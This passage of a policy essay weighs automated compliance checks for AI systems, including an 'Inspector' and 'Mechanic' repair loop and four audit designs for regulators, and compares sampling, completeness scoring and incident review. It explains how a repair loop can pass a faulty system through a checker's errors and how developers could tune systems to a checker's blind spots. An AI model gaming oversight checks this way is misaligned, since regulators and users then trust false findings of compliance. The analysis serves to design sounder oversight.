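By lowering the cost of compliance, automated tools can make checks more frequent as well as produce documents faster. An inspector who visits on one random day a year has an 8% chance of arriving during a fault that lasts 30 days, whereas an automatic daily check will run within a day of the fault's start. A check of this kind might have exposed the gap in Anthropic's misuse classifier.

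Marino and Lane want to make such checks the normal way to comply. They argue that AI systems change so often that any human assessment is out of date by the time it is finished. In their plan, a program called the Inspector examines the whole system, including its data, models, code and logs, and reports any violation. A second program, the Mechanic, fixes the system, for example by removing bad training data or retraining the model. The two steps repeat until the Inspector finds no violations. This is still a research plan. Marino and Lane say that existing tools check only some aspects of a system, that some of the repair tools do not exist yet, and that nobody has built the collection of complete real systems needed to test the idea.

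Marino and Lane consider a false finding of compliance the most serious error, and the loop between the Inspector and the Mechanic can make it more likely. Suppose the Inspector wrongly passes 5% of faulty versions, and the Mechanic can't fix the fault but keeps producing new variants. If the Inspector's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 variants passes is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰), and the loop stops once one does. Marino and Lane would have the system detect endless loops and perhaps pause the AI, so a low limit on the number of attempts would be a sensible addition. They also suggest that a regulator could run the Inspector as an external check. This would make it harder for the developer to tune its system to the Inspector's blind spots.

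The Inspector also needs accurate, up-to-date information on everything relevant about the system, some of which may come from outside suppliers. Verifying such information without direct access to the data or model is an open research problem. An Inspector that received a false number would not detect the error, a risk illustrated by the disputed stack figure in the Camry case.

Regulators stand to gain at least as much as companies. If one of 1,000 trace links is false, an auditor who reads 30 at random has a 3% chance of finding it. If an AI model first read all 1,000 and flagged 90% of false links and 5% of sound ones, the auditor would have about 51 links to read and a 90% chance that the false one was among them. The model would need access to the requirement and the full test, and it couldn't flag a link whose test was well designed but never run.

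Fuller records would also help show whether traceability improves safety, which recall statistics could not. If software recorded every change, test and complaint in a standard form, researchers could compare well-traced products with badly traced ones. Regulators would have to give them access to the records, though, and New York's law keeps AI incident reports out of public records.

Ohm warns that if machines can comply with any rule, lawmakers may write rules that no person can understand. An inspector who can't understand a rule can't tell whether a compliance tool applied it correctly.

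### Four designs for a regulator

A regulator that accepts machine-written records still has to decide what to look at. The designs below differ mainly in how easily a company can satisfy them without improving safety.

| Design | What it can expose | How a careless company could pass | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score how complete the record is | Missing tests and documents | Generate the missing entries | Weak, and weaker as generation gets cheaper |
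| Sample entries and test whether they are true | False entries, copied assessments | Hope to escape the sample | Direct evidence that it finds more problems |
| Require records made during the work | Work that never happened, skipped updates | Log routine entries without thinking | Mostly indirect |
| Compare the record with incidents | All kinds of error, including wrong requirements | Hide the incident | Aviation's record, without a comparison group |

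Scoring the completeness of trace links takes little effort and is easy to defend in court. The main evidence for it is the association Rempel and Mäder found between complete links and fewer defects, but the developers they studied made links by choice and were not being scored. A score changes why developers make links, and it measures little once a tool can fill any cell in the traceability matrix. It is still somewhat useful where a gap is embarrassing and hard to hide, such as when a developer has to publish the results of a named test.

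Sampling has the best evidence for its immediate purpose, finding bad records. The clearest comparison comes from New York City's hiring law, where the state comptroller's auditors found far more potential violations than the enforcing department had found among the same companies. METR found a miscounted survey in Anthropic's February report only by reading the underlying evidence. The AICPA has now adopted sampling for audit firms. It tells reviewers that one SOC 2 file is often not enough, and suggests comparing about five from different partners with each other and with earlier years.

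Comparing reports matters because a copied report may look good on its own. If 80% of a firm's reports are copies, five random ones will include at least two copies 99% of the time. If 30% are copies, the figure is 47%, so a firm that copies only occasionally has a fair chance of going undetected. The AICPA says that its programme of second reviews by experts has improved the work of both firms and reviewers since the mid-2010s, though this is its assessment of its own programme. Such a scheme also needs timely and accurate records. NYSED (2026), the New York agency that oversees accountants, reports that published peer-review information is late and in some cases inaccurate. In public company audits, a separate US regulator's inspectors found significantly fewer cases of insufficient evidence in 2025 than in 2024, according to Journal of Accountancy, but the figures don't show whether inspection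 caused the improvement.

Companies can't easily backdate records made during the work. In its 2026 guidance on production software, the FDA prefers logs to screenshots for much the same reason, and an AI developer can log every training run and test with little effort. No experiment seems to show that such records are more accurate than ones people write afterwards. The telecommunications company with automatically filled templates made its records at the right time, but most were useless. Regulators can reduce the risk of useless records by asking for ones that the work needs, such as the file that launches a test, instead of forms that nobody reads until an audit.

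Comparing records with incidents means checking, after something goes wrong, which of the company's earlier entries were false or missing. It is the only one of the four designs that regularly exposes wrong requirements, because a wrong requirement can hurt people whether or not it was traced. Rushby counts such investigations among the reasons for aviation's safety, though nobody can separate their effect from that of its other practices. The AI laws in New York and California already require incident reports, so the states would need only the power to demand the earlier records as well. However, somebody has to be harmed or nearly harmed first, which makes this a poor way to learn about catastrophes, and companies may hide what they can. Punishing companies for the number of reports they file will lead them to file fewer, so a regulator would do better to punish failures to report and records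 that an incident proves false.

No trial has shown that any of these designs reduces injuries. The best outcome evidence is still the fall in workplace injuries after safety certification, and it favours sampling over scoring only to the extent that the auditors inspected the workplace as well as the paperwork.

For AI, a regulator could run the missing randomized trial of compliance checks only where there are enough companies. New York's heaviest duties probably fall on about a dozen firms, which is far too few. The AI Act's high-risk rules will cover many more systems from December 2027. National authorities could randomly assign companies to either a completeness check or tests of a sample of their records, then count the incidents in each group. The count would have to include complaints from users and hospitals as well as the companies' own reports. The trial would have to start before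 companies routinely use automatically generated documents.
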